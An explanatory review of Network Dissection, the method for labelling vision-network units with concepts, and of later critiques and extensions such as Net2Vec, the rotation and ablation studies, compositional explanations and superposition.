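# Critiques and Extensions of Bolei Zhou's Network Dissection

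## How Network Dissection labels a unit

Network Dissection labels the internal units of an image-recognition neural network with words. For each unit, it compares the regions where the unit responds, over thousands of photographs, with the regions that people have marked as car, grass or wood, and names the unit after the best match. David Bau and Bolei Zhou, who contributed equally, introduced the method with colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in *Network Dissection* (2017). Later researchers have disputed most of the choices behind it, though they still use it for comparison. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), for instance, Network Dissection's labels changed less over 100 random resamples of the data than those of CLIP-Dissect, a later method that needs no pixel annotations.

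### Units and activation maps

Network Dissection works on convolutional neural networks, which pass an image through a stack of layers. Each convolutional layer has a set of filters, which are small grids of learned weights. A filter slides across the layer's input and produces a number at each position, high where the input resembles the filter's pattern and low elsewhere. These numbers form an activation map. A unit is one filter with its map, though some papers use the term "channel" or "neuron" instead.

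AlexNet, a 2012 network used in much of the early work, has five convolutional layers, conv1 to conv5. The first has 96 units, each producing a 55-by-55 map of values, and the last has 256 units with 13-by-13 maps. Training adjusts the weights to make the network's final answers correct, without specifying what any unit should respond to. A particular unit, such as unit 79 of conv5, may or may not respond to something that has a name.

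In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014), an early attempt to label units, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues studied an AlexNet-type network trained to sort 2.4 million photographs into 205 kinds of scene, such as bedroom or street. The network was given no labels for objects such as beds or cars. The researchers showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, the 60 image regions that activated a unit most strongly, and asked them to name the common theme and strike out the images that did not fit. Many units detected objects. In the pooled output of the last convolutional layer, 15 units responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps, each to a different type. Of the 256 units there, 115 detected no object.

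Human labelling is slow and costs money. MIT News' *Peering into neural networks* describes the 2017 method as a fully automated version of the earlier system, and adds that some of the networks in the new paper were so large that the old method would have cost too much. But Network Dissection needs a fixed dictionary, which Zhou and colleagues had deliberately avoided in 2014. They let workers write any phrase they liked because a fixed dictionary might bias the answers or hide interesting properties.

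### Broden

The dictionary comes from Broden, short for "broadly and densely labeled dataset". Bau and colleagues built it by merging five existing collections of annotated images, and Zhou, Bau and colleagues, in the slides for their *Network Dissection* talk, give its size as 63,305 images and 1,197 concepts. The concepts fall into six categories: 468 scenes, 584 objects, 234 object parts, 32 materials, 47 textures and 11 colours. (These add up to more than 1,197, presumably because some words count in more than one category.)

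Every concept corresponds to an English word and has at least ten example images. The researchers merged synonyms and dropped distinctions of position, so a black pixel on a cat's left front leg has the labels "cat", "leg" and "black". People outlined objects and parts, while a program assigned each pixel one of the eleven colour names. Scene and texture labels apply to whole images. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, an early successor to Network Dissection, counted only 682 concepts with pixel-level annotations.

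### From activation map to label

The procedure starts by running every Broden image through the finished network and storing the activation maps. It requires no further training. For each unit $k$ it then pools all the values $a_k$ that the unit produced, at every location in every image, and sets a threshold $T_k$ so that only the top 0.5% lie above it:

$$P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005$$

A conv5 unit with a 13 by 13 map yields 169 values per image, so on average fewer than one location per image exceeds the unit's threshold. Because each unit has its own threshold, a unit whose values are all small has the same fraction of locations above its threshold as one whose values are large.

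The maps are much coarser than the photographs. The method enlarges each one to the size of the annotation by bilinear interpolation, which fills in the new points with weighted averages of their neighbours. It then turns the enlarged map into a binary mask $M_k(x)$ for image $x$: a pixel belongs to the mask if its value reaches $T_k$, and otherwise not. The annotation supplies a second mask, $L_c(x)$, which contains the pixels that carry concept $c$. What remains is to compare the two, and for this the method uses intersection over union (IoU), summed over the dataset:

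$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

The bars denote the number of pixels. Suppose a unit's masks cover 1,000 pixels, the concept "road" covers 2,000, and 400 pixels belong to both. The union is 1,000 + 2,000 − 400 = 2,600 pixels, so the score is 400/2,600, or about 0.15. In conv5 of an AlexNet that classifies scenes, unit 107 matches "road" at 0.15 and unit 79 matches "car" at 0.13.

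The method computes this score for each unit-concept pair. If a unit's highest score exceeds 0.04, the unit counts as a detector and is labeled with the concept that gave that score. Otherwise, it gets no label.

To compare whole layers, Bau and colleagues count unique detectors, the number of different concepts that at least one unit detects. This number can be much lower than the number of detectors because several units often detect the same concept. In the AlexNet just mentioned, 81 of the 256 conv5 units detect objects, but they detect only 40 different objects. In *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, Zhou, Bau and Torralba report 774 object detectors for only 84 different objects in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet, a much deeper network.

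### What a score means

An IoU of 0.15 looks poor to anyone used to scores that run from 0 to 1. Much of the reason lies in the threshold. A unit's mask covers about 0.5% of all pixels, by construction. Take a concept that covers 5% of them, and a unit so good that its whole mask falls inside the concept. The intersection is 0.5%, the union is 5%, and the score is 0.1. No unit can do better on that concept. In general the ceiling is the smaller of the two areas divided by the larger, which makes the cut-off of 0.04 a very different demand for different concepts:

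| Share of pixels that the concept covers | Highest possible IoU | Share of the unit's mask that must fall on the concept to reach 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.0 | 8% |
| 1% | 0.5 | 12% |
| 5% | 0.1 | 42% |
| 12.5% | 0.04 | 100% |

A concept that covers more than an eighth of the pixels cannot become a label. Colours come close to this limit. Each pixel has one of eleven colour names, so the average colour covers 9% of the pixels and its IoU can be at most about 0.055.

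This arithmetic is simplified. The sums in the formula include only images that have some label of the same category as the concept, because not every source collection annotated every category. The effect is clearest for textures, whose 47 types have about 140 images each and together make up at most a tenth of Broden. A unit that fired only on those images would cover nearly 5% of their pixels rather than 0.5%, and its ceiling for a texture covering the same share would be close to 1. A unit that mostly fires elsewhere has a lower ceiling than the table gives.

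*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), a philosophical critique, objects that even the best example units reach an IoU of only about 0.3, which it interprets as a 30% match, and that the cut-off of 0.04 is low and unexplained. The ceiling on IoU greatly weakens the first objection, since even a perfect unit would score far below 1 on most large concepts. A result in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) also weakens it. An airplane unit with an IoU of just 0.09, used as a classifier on photographs from a different dataset, told airplanes from other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy (guessing gives 50%).

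The second complaint is harder to dismiss. A mask scattered at random would average below 0.005, so 0.04 is well above chance for any single concept. But the method picks the best of more than a thousand concepts, and for a small concept an overlap of 8% is enough to reach 0.04. Bau and colleagues reply in the 2017 paper that a different cut-off changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. This is a good defence of the comparisons between networks, but it gives much less support to the label on any particular unit.

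*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), the longer journal version, justifies the 0.5% threshold by comparing it with other values. With a looser threshold, more units got generic labels such as colours and textures. Two units that matched "painting" and "horse" at 0.5% were both labelled as detectors of brown. With a tighter threshold, the method missed some objects. Part of this must be due to the ceiling again, since a bigger mask gives a big concept a better chance of matching. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) reports the same shift from objects to colours, but attributes it to units that respond to different concepts at different strengths.

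The 2020 paper keeps the top 1% of activations, which doubles the size of the mask, but leaves the IoU cut-off at 4%. The larger mask doubles the highest IoU a large concept can reach, so scores from the two versions are not directly comparable. The paper also replaces the human annotators with a segmentation model, a network that outlines objects automatically. The model supplies 1,825 concepts, but its outlines are less reliable than Broden's, since it averages an IoU of 23.4% on objects.

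### The human check

A high IoU shows that a unit and an annotation overlap. Bau and colleagues also tested whether people considered the labels fair descriptions, using an AlexNet trained on Places205, the set of 205 scene types from the 2014 study. Raters first checked the phrases that people had written for each unit in that study and discarded the units whose phrases they did not confirm. This left 57 of 96 units at conv1 and 194 of 256 at conv5, which the researchers called interpretable. For each of these units, raters then saw 15 images with the most strongly activating patches highlighted, together with a word or phrase, and answered yes or no to whether it described most of the patches. The human phrases and automatic labels were mixed together, and raters did not know which was which.

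At conv5 the raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the human ones. At conv1 the figures were 37% and 82%. At the three layers in between, the raters accepted 54% to 59% of the automatic labels.

The method does best in the last layer, where most of the object detectors are, but even there it scores 20 points below people. The journal version breaks the conv5 result down by category. On object units, the automatic labels scored 75% and the human labels 90%. The automatic labels scored slightly higher on scene units, 86% against 81%, but much lower on texture units, 39% against 96%. Some of the mismatches were close. For one conv4 unit, the method chose the texture "chequered" where people had written "windows", and both descriptions fit the same pictures.

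The test favors the method more than it may appear to. It excludes the 62 conv5 units that people could not describe, and the raters saw only each unit's strongest responses, so a label could pass without fitting anything the unit does at lower activations.

### Three assumptions

The procedure assumes that a single unit represents each concept. It scores units one at a time, so it cannot identify five units that detect a bicycle together. Bau and colleagues expected networks to spread some concepts over several units, but they measured single units because they wanted to know how far a network separates concepts from one another. They also had evidence that single units are special, since random mixtures of units matched far fewer concepts than single units did in a test.

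Network Dissection also assumes that each unit corresponds to one concept. If several concepts pass the cut-off for a unit, the method keeps only the top-scoring one, which loses information if the unit is polysemantic (responds to several unrelated things).

The last assumption is that Broden contains the concept a unit detects. Bau and colleagues warned in 2017 that a unit which matches an understandable concept will score badly if Broden lacks that concept. The journal version gives two examples: Broden has no entry for the corner of a room, and a unit for the legs of wooden stools is so specific that it would score low on "chair". An unlabelled unit may therefore be meaningless, or it may detect a concept that Broden lacks, and the score cannot distinguish the two cases. The human check suggests that the second case is common in the early layers. People found phrases for 57 of the conv1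 units, and Bau and colleagues attributed the low score of their own labels there to Broden's colours and textures, which matched only a minority of those units well. Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026), in *LINE*, still list predefined vocabularies among the usual limits of methods that label units.

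## Whether to label single units or combinations of units

Network Dissection scores units one at a time, which makes sense only if single units match concepts better than arbitrary combinations of units do. In 2014, Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that they do not, because the images that most activated a random combination looked as coherent as those that most activated a single unit. The 2017 paper tested this claim using IoU scores instead of visual impressions.

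### The rotation test

At each location in an image, the conv5 layer of AlexNet produces 256 numbers, one per unit. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in a 256-dimensional space with one axis for each unit. Rotating the axes gives the same point 256 new coordinates, each a weighted sum of all the old ones. Reversing the rotation recovers the original numbers, so the rotated layer keeps all the information in the original.

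Bau and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on Places205, applied a random rotation $Q$ to its conv5 output, and scored each new axis as if it were a unit. The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors than the original. They also applied partial rotations $Q^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ from 0 (no rotation) to 1 (full rotation), and the number of detectors fell as $\alpha$ increased.

The large drop in the number of detectors after rotation means that directions matching a concept are unusual, and that training tends to put units on or near them. If most directions matched some concept, a rotation would exchange one set of concepts for another and leave their number about the same. The rotation loses no information, since a network that first undoes it classifies every image exactly as before.

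In the journal version, Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on two more AlexNets, one trained on Places365 and one on ImageNet, and both lost detectors. They also retrained the final layers from scratch to check whether a network can learn from rotated features. Accuracy on Places365 was 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without it. Rotation can therefore make a layer much harder to label while leaving it about as useful for classification.

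The journal version also contains a possible explanation for the 2014 result. For some concepts, such as heads, the top images of a random mixture look very consistent, but the mixture has a lower IoU over the whole dataset than the best single unit. Someone who looked only at the top images would miss the difference.

*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) attributes the special status of single units to the activation function, the step after each layer that, for example, turns negative values into zero. This function normally acts on each unit separately. When the experimenters built activation functions that acted along other directions, the activations clustered around those directions instead. Training conditions matter too. Zhou and colleagues found far fewer detectors in an AlexNet with batch normalization, a common technique that rescales each unit's values during training, although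 its accuracy was slightly higher. They suspected that the rescaling makes it easier for a network to rotate its axes as it learns.

But a random mixture is a weak baseline. In a random direction through 256 dimensions, each unit has a typical weight of only about 1/16, so the test compares single units with blends of the entire layer. It doesn't measure how a single unit compares with a combination of five or ten units chosen to match a concept.

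### Net2Vec

Net2Vec makes that second comparison. Fong and Vedaldi first argue that a network needs far more concepts to interpret a complex scene than a layer usually has units, so at least some concepts must use combinations of units. Broden, for instance, has 682 pixel-annotated concepts, or 2.7 for every unit in AlexNet's conv5. The argument is suggestive, but it assumes that the network needs all those concepts, and a network trained to recognise objects may have no use for many of them.

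Net2Vec lets every unit in a layer contribute to every concept. It keeps Network Dissection's threshold $T_k$ for each unit. For each concept it then learns one weight $w_k$ per unit and predicts a mask:

$$M(x;w)=\sigma\left(\sum_k w_k\,\mathbb{1}[A_k(x)>T_k]\right),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $A_k(x)$ is the activation map of unit $k$ for image $x$, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 where the map exceeds the threshold and 0 elsewhere. At each location, the method adds the weights of the units that exceed their thresholds. The sigmoid $\sigma$ converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1, and the mask includes the location if this number is above one half, meaning the sum is positive.

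Suppose that "dog" has a weight of 2 on one unit, 1 on a second and −1.5 on a third. Where only the first and third units are active, the weights add up to 0.5, so the mask includes that location. It excludes locations where only the second and third are active, because the sum there is −0.5. If one weight is 1 and all the others are 0, the formula gives a single unit's mask, as in Network Dissection.

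Fong and Vedaldi learned the weights on one part of Broden and measured IoU on another. They also chose the best single unit for each concept on the training part, so neither method had seen the test images. In a second task, classification, they used each unit's average activation to predict whether a concept appears anywhere in an image. For an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, the learned weights matched or beat the best single unit for the following shares of concepts:

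| Layer | Segmentation (IoU) | Classification (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 91.6% | 87.8% |
| conv2 | 86.8% | 90.2% |
| conv3 | 84.0% | 85.0% |
| conv4 | 82.3% | 87.9% |
| conv5 | 75.7% | 88.1% |

The paper reports that the best single unit outperforms the combination for around 10% of concepts. This is roughly right for classification but too low for segmentation, where the figure is almost a quarter at conv5. Fong and Vedaldi attribute these failures to the fitting procedure. The concepts involved mostly cover less than 1% of an image or have only 10 to 100 training examples. Failures also increase in later layers, which fits this explanation because later activation maps are coarser, making small objects harder to outline. But the increase could also occur because single units in later layers match concepts better, and the experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

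The combinations need not be large. Fong and Vedaldi retrained the weights using only the units that had received the largest weights for a concept. In conv5 segmentation, average performance peaked at about 8 units for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Performance for parts and materials then declined, probably because the extra weights made the fit less stable. Classification needed more units, and its performance levelled off by about 50 units for most categories.

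The same experiments show that concepts share units. In segmentation, about 15% of the conv1 units were each the best unit for at least 20 concepts. This is weaker evidence of sharing than it seems, because the best unit for a concept can still detect it very poorly. Fong and Vedaldi report in *Supplementary Materials for 'Net2Vec'* that unit 19 of conv1 was the best unit for 25 concepts, with IoUs from 0.25 for "aquarium" to zero for "wave". Conv5 provides better evidence, because 13 of its units scored above 0.15 on each of several concepts. One of them, unit 66, matched horses, sheep and cows about equally well, and seems to detect the torso of a farm animal, a concept that Broden lacks.

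Fong and Vedaldi also looked at results on individual images, which a score summed over the dataset can hide. For "dog" and "train", the best single unit had an IoU of zero on many images that contained the concept, often because none of its activations exceeded the threshold. A unit's strongest responses can also be misleading. When images were ranked by how strongly they activated the best unit for "train", the first one containing a train was 27th.

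Fong and Vedaldi also treat a concept's learned weights as a vector and compare it with other concepts' vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. In segmentation, the nearest neighbours of "dog" are "cat" at 0.81 and "horse" at 0.73. In classification, they are "muzzle" at 0.73 and "paw" at 0.65. Apparently, outlining a dog relies on features that dogs share with other animals, while detecting one somewhere in an image relies on evidence that tends to appear with it. A list of one label per unit doesn't show how concepts relate in this way. The example also shows that a concept vector depends on the task used to fit it as well as on the network.

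### What the comparison proves

Combining 256 units with adjustable weights predictably outperforms choosing one of them. Testing on separate images rules out mere memorisation of the training set, and the peak at 8 or 16 units shows that the gain does not require the whole layer. But a successful fit shows only that a concept can be read from a combination of units. The network's later layers may never combine them that way.

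Part of the segmentation gain from combining units probably comes from the threshold, which limits a single unit's mask to 0.5% of all locations, while sixteen units together can cover up to 8%. A fairer comparison would use a lower threshold for the single unit on each concept. The threshold cannot explain the whole advantage of combinations, because they usually do better in classification too, which uses average activations without any threshold.

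Net2Vec also computes IoU differently from Network Dissection. Fong and Vedaldi sum only over images that contain the concept, so masks that appear on other images don't lower the score. A combination that outlines cats as well as it outlines dogs can still score well on "dog". The scores are useful for comparing combinations with single units, since both are measured the same way, but they are weaker evidence of whether either one is specific to its concept.

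Net2Vec's combinations tend to give large weights to units that already match the concept on their own. For each concept, Fong and Vedaldi compared the units' positive weights with their individual IoUs. The two correlated significantly for 82% of concepts at conv5 and 47% at conv1. For the concepts with a significant correlation, single-unit labels still capture part of how the network represents them.

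The results of the rotation test and Net2Vec are compatible, because a single unit matches concepts better than a random mixture of units does, and a small mixture chosen for a concept usually does better still. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) measured all three cases with the same score in 12 language models. They matched each unit of one model to the most similar axis of another, then computed the correlation between the pair on new sentences. The correlation averaged 0.27 for the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation, a small gap that appeared in every pair of models. A rotation fitted to maximise the match gave a much higher correlation than either. The three cases ranked in the same order when they matched axes to linguistic features such as grammatical correctness.

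Vision networks appear to favour single units more strongly. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, found that unit axes were consistent across networks with different architectures and training goals. De Varda and colleagues cite later work by Khosla's group in which the original axes of convolutional networks came much closer to the best rotation than those of language models. These studies measure agreement between systems, so they do not settle how many units a particular concept needs, but they suggest that the 2017 result was not specific to AlexNet.

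Some recent work covers both single units and combinations. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) defines a unit as any function that maps the input to a single number. This includes neurons, channels, weighted combinations and the features of sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to split a layer's activity into simpler components.

### Whether single units matter to the output

A unit may match a concept without contributing much to the network's decisions. The usual test is ablation: switch the unit off and see what changes. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used it to question the focus on selective units. They studied a small network trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), an 11-layer convolutional network trained on ten kinds of small images (CIFAR-10) and a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet. For each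 unit they computed a class selectivity index:

$$\text{selectivity}=\frac{\mu_{max}-\mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max}+\mu_{-max}}$$

Here $\mu_{max}$ is the unit's mean activity for the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{-max}$ is its mean activity over all the other classes. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one. They then set units to zero and measured how much the network's performance on test images dropped.

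Selective units were no more important than others. The correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095 on MNIST and −0.428 on CIFAR-10, so on CIFAR-10 removing a more selective unit tended to do less harm. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later ones showed no relationship. In a separate experiment with 200 CIFAR-10 networks, the five that generalised best also withstood the removal of units better than the five that generalised worst. Morcos and colleagues concluded that highly selective units might even harm a network, and that methods that focus on them might be misleading. They added that they had measured selectivity for classes rather than features, so the result might not extend to units that detect something like a bed or a wheel.

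The Network Dissection group replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018), arguing that overall accuracy was the wrong thing to measure. Removing a conv5 unit that responds to beds from an AlexNet trained on Places365 lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. Overall accuracy barely changes because it averages over 365 classes, so a loss of 23 points on one class lowers it by just 0.06 points.

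For more than half of the conv5 units, removing that unit alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, although no single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that a unit's class selectivity is a poor predictor of its effect on overall accuracy, but found it a good predictor of the largest loss on any one class.

Looking for the worst-hit of 365 classes will always turn up some large losses by chance. To control for this in their reply, Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer at random, as in the 2017 test, and removed one rotated axis at a time. The largest class losses were smaller than when they removed real units, so the concentration of damage in a few classes is specific to units.

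They also tested whether a unit's concept scores predict which class its removal would harm most. They trained a classifier on units from three trained copies of the network, using each unit's IoUs with all the Broden concepts as input. On units from two other copies, it chose correctly among 365 classes 38.7% of the time. Class selectivity did about as well, at 38.1%. This is better support for Network Dissection than the bed example, because it connects the scores behind the labels to the network's behaviour across many units.

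The dispute was therefore largely about what it means for a unit to matter. Later results supported either side, depending on the measure of importance. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution*, again found that class-selective units were not critical to generalization. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found some units that mattered to most classes, others that mattered only to particular classes, and some that did not matter at all.

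Ablation also raises the question of combinations again. When Zhou and colleagues removed the units that most affected a class one after another, accuracy on that class fell by an average of about 28 points after five removals and more than 40 after ten. Removing random units made almost no difference. In 2020, Bau and colleagues extended this work to VGG-16, a deeper network trained on the same 365 scene types. They used training images to rank the 512 units in its last convolutional layer by importance to each class, then tested the removals on separate images.

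For "ski resort", the four most important units detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. The researchers measured how well the network told ski resorts from all other scenes, a task on which guessing gives 50%:

| Units removed | Accuracy on "ski resort" |
|---|---|
| None | 81.4% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% |
| All except the 20 most important | 77.7% |

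Removing the top 20 units barely reduced the network's accuracy over all 365 classes, from 53.3% to 52.6%. The pattern also held beyond ski resorts. On average, removing a class's 20 most important units reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points. A class thus depends on a small group of units, many of which have recognisable labels. The units that matched concepts best also tended to be important to more classes.

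In the classifier, Bau and colleagues chose units by their effect and looked at the labels afterwards. They reversed the order in an experiment with a generative adversarial network (GAN), which produces new images. They ranked the units in one layer by their IoU with "tree" and switched off the top 20. This removed 53.3% of the tree pixels from 10,000 generated pictures of churches and left the buildings intact, so the labels correctly predicted what the units would do. But almost half of the tree pixels remained, so these 20 units did not account for everything the network used to draw trees.

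## How to describe a unit that responds to several things

Some units, called polysemantic, respond to things with no obvious connection, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. A single label leaves out part of what such a unit does. Researchers have tried describing the unit with several concepts, and have also looked for combinations of units that together respond to a single thing.

### Superposition

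The most common explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, the idea that a layer represents more features than it has units. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) defines it as $y = Az$, where $z$ lists the strengths of $n$ features, $y$ lists the activations of $m$ units, and $m$ is smaller than $n$. Each column of the matrix $A$ is one feature's direction. An $m$-dimensional space can hold only $m$ directions at right angles to one another, so some features must interfere.

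A layer with two units can represent three features. For example, a cat might produce the activations (1, 0), a tree (0, 1) and a car (0.8, 0.6). The first unit responds to cats and cars and the second to trees and cars, but each of the three things still has its own pattern. If a cat and a tree appear together, they produce (1, 1), which looks much like a strong response to a car. A network can store features this way with little confusion if they rarely occur together.

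Superposition would explain why many concepts shared units in Net2Vec, but it isn't the only possible cause. In *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, Gupta and Kumar (2025) point out that polysemantic units can also result from noise during training or from L1 regularization (a penalty that pushes values towards zero), neither of which has to do with a shortage of units.

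Gupta and Kumar also scored the units of a ResNet-50 by checking whether the 50 image patches that most strongly activated each unit split into distinct clusters. Units in the network's last stage scored higher than those in the stage before. Two of the score's three parts weaken the evidence for this trend. One uses randomly rotated copies of the data as a baseline, but rotation preserves the distances between points, so the copies contain the same clusters as the original. The other is higher when the clusters match image classes, which later layers probably separate better anyway.

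Some units may only look polysemantic. InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, has a well-known unit that responds to both cats and cars. According to *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026), the researcher Cammarata argued in 2026 that this unit detects a shape that cats and cars share. If so, the unit responds to one thing, but it is hard to describe because that thing has no everyday name.

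### Compositional Explanations

*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) extended Network Dissection by labelling each unit with a logical formula, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". This formula's mask contains the pixels labelled "water" or "river" but not "blue". The rest of the procedure stays the same. A formula's length is the number of concepts in it, so a formula of length 1 is an ordinary Network Dissection label.

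Mu and Andreas applied the method to the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, using 1,105 concepts. Each new concept can be attached in three ways (OR, AND, AND NOT), which makes about 12 billion formulas of length 3. That was too many to try, so they used beam search. This search starts with the ten best single concepts, extends each with every other concept in all three ways, keeps the ten best results and repeats. Reaching length 3 takes about 66,000 extra comparisons, but the search misses any formula whose first part scores badly, even if the complete formula would score well.

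Longer formulas can match a unit more closely. Network Dissection labels unit 106 "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula of length 3 scores 0.12, and one of length 10 scores 0.17. The length-10 formula joins eight concepts with OR, including tennis courts, baseball fields and bullrings, and excludes football fields and railings. The unit apparently detects sports fields in general, and "bullring" was the closest single concept.

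Across all 512 units, the mean IoU rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of length 10, with little improvement after that. Mu and Andreas then inspected 128 randomly chosen units by hand. They judged that 88 of them (69%) had learned a meaningful combination of concepts and that the other 40 (31%) were polysemantic. The 88 fell into three groups:

- 50 units matched concepts with related meanings, for example concepts to do with towers or bathrooms.
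- 28 units matched concepts that look alike in some way but have unrelated meanings.
- 10 units matched a narrower version of a concept, such as water that isn't blue.

One unit in the second group had the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". Mu and Andreas concluded that it detects vertical rails, a concept that Broden lacks, so the formula had to list objects that contain them. The 31% therefore depends on who inspects the units. Someone who didn't notice the rails would have counted this unit as polysemantic, and some of the 40 units may respond to a common element that nobody spotted.

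### How much a higher score proves

The rise in mean IoU is weak evidence by itself. In a full search, the best score can't fall when longer formulas are allowed, because the shorter ones remain available. It also takes little to raise the score. Suppose a formula's IoU is $I/U$, and OR adds a concept with $i$ new pixels inside the unit's mask and $e$ new pixels outside it. The score becomes $(I+i)/(U+e)$, which is an improvement whenever

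$$\frac{i}{e} > \frac{I}{U}$$

At an IoU of 0.06, a concept therefore improves the formula if about 6% of the pixels it adds fall inside the mask. That is more than ten times the share expected by chance, but the other 94% can fall anywhere outside it.

OR enlarges a concept that is too small for the unit's mask, while AND and AND NOT trim one that is too large, and either change can raise the ceiling on IoU. Results in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* suggest that much of the gain in IoU comes from this higher ceiling. On a ResNet-18, formulas of length 3 raised the mean IoU from 0.05 to 0.08, but the share of a unit's strongest activations that fell on the labelled regions rose only from 14% to 15%.

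Mu and Andreas also took the variety of the formulas as a sign that units are highly specialised. With single concepts, only 42% of the labels belonged to just one unit, and 15 units shared the label "pool table". With formulas of length 3, 97% were unique. But with billions of formulas to choose from, even two units that do nearly the same thing will rarely get the same formula.

The network's accuracy provides more independent evidence. Mu and Andreas measured how often the network classified images correctly when a given unit was active, and found that accuracy tended to be higher for units with a higher IoU (r = 0.31). The correlation was negative (r = −0.60) when they repeated the analysis on a model for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Many of that model's units relied on shortcuts, such as treating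 the word "nobody" as a sign of contradiction. A short formula describes such a unit very well, but the model makes more mistakes when the unit is active. A unit with a high IoU is therefore easy to describe, but accuracy may be higher or lower when it is active, depending on the task.

The formulas also predicted some of the models' errors. Mu and Andreas edited inputs by hand to activate or suppress particular units, and in several examples the model's prediction changed as they expected. Some of the edited images also fooled other networks trained on the same scenes.

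### Beyond the strongest activations

Like Network Dissection, Mu and Andreas examined only the top 0.5% of a unit's activations. Clustered Compositional Explanations (2023) extends their method by clustering all of a unit's non-zero activations into five ranges and searching for a separate formula of length 3 for each. In a ResNet-18, unit 455 responded to streets in increasingly specific settings as its activation rose. Unit 368 responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges, which a single threshold would have missed.

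The 2023 paper calls a range "unspecialized" if its formula is one that the search also tends to return for random activations:

| Activation range | Mean IoU | Units for which the range is unspecialized |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 93% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0% |
| 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 0% |

The least meaningful formulas thus have the highest scores. Most of them are unions of colours and other very common concepts, and untrained networks produced the same kind of formula in all five ranges. The lowest range probably scores well because it covers far more pixels than the highest, so IoU scores from different ranges are not comparable.

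When the researchers inspected 128 units by hand, they judged about 85% to be polysemantic, compared with the 31% that Mu and Andreas had found. This doesn't mean the earlier figure was wrong, because the 2023 criterion is much stricter and counts a unit as polysemantic unless its formulas for all five ranges are related. The researchers also warn that such judgements are subjective.

### Finding the best formula

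Beam search can miss the best formula, and nobody knew how often it did until *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2026) introduced an algorithm that always finds the best one. For each partial formula, the algorithm calculates the highest and lowest IoU that any extension could reach. It discards a partial formula and all its extensions if their highest possible IoU is below one that another formula is sure to reach. With Broden's concepts and formulas of length 3, the algorithm took about 96 minutes per unit, roughly as long as ordinary beam search.

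| Network | Units for which beam search missed the optimal formula | Mean IoU of beam search on those units | Mean IoU of the optimal formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 9% | 0.073 | 0.077 |
| AlexNet | 23% | 0.046 | 0.049 |
| DenseNet-161 | 39% | 0.039 | 0.041 |

The gains in IoU are tiny, and for some of these units the two formulas had the same score. Even then, the optimal formula can be less misleading. For one unit, beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the unit does not respond to ball pits in dining rooms. The dataset contains no examples of this, so it cannot support that part of the formula. The optimal formula, "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", excludes dining rooms only for flowers, which do appear there.

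For AlexNet and DenseNet, both averages are close to Network Dissection's cut-off of 0.04. A better search doesn't help much if neither formula describes the unit well.

### Absent concepts

The NOT in unit 106's formula excludes football fields, which means the unit's strongest activations seldom fall on them in the probing dataset. The formula doesn't show whether football fields suppress the unit or have no effect on it.

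Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, separate the two cases with a causal definition: a unit encodes the absence of a concept if adding that concept to an image lowers the unit's activation. A network can do this by combining a negative weight from a unit that detects the concept with a positive input from elsewhere. In one example, a classifier identifies an Irish setter partly by the absence of snouts typical of other breeds.

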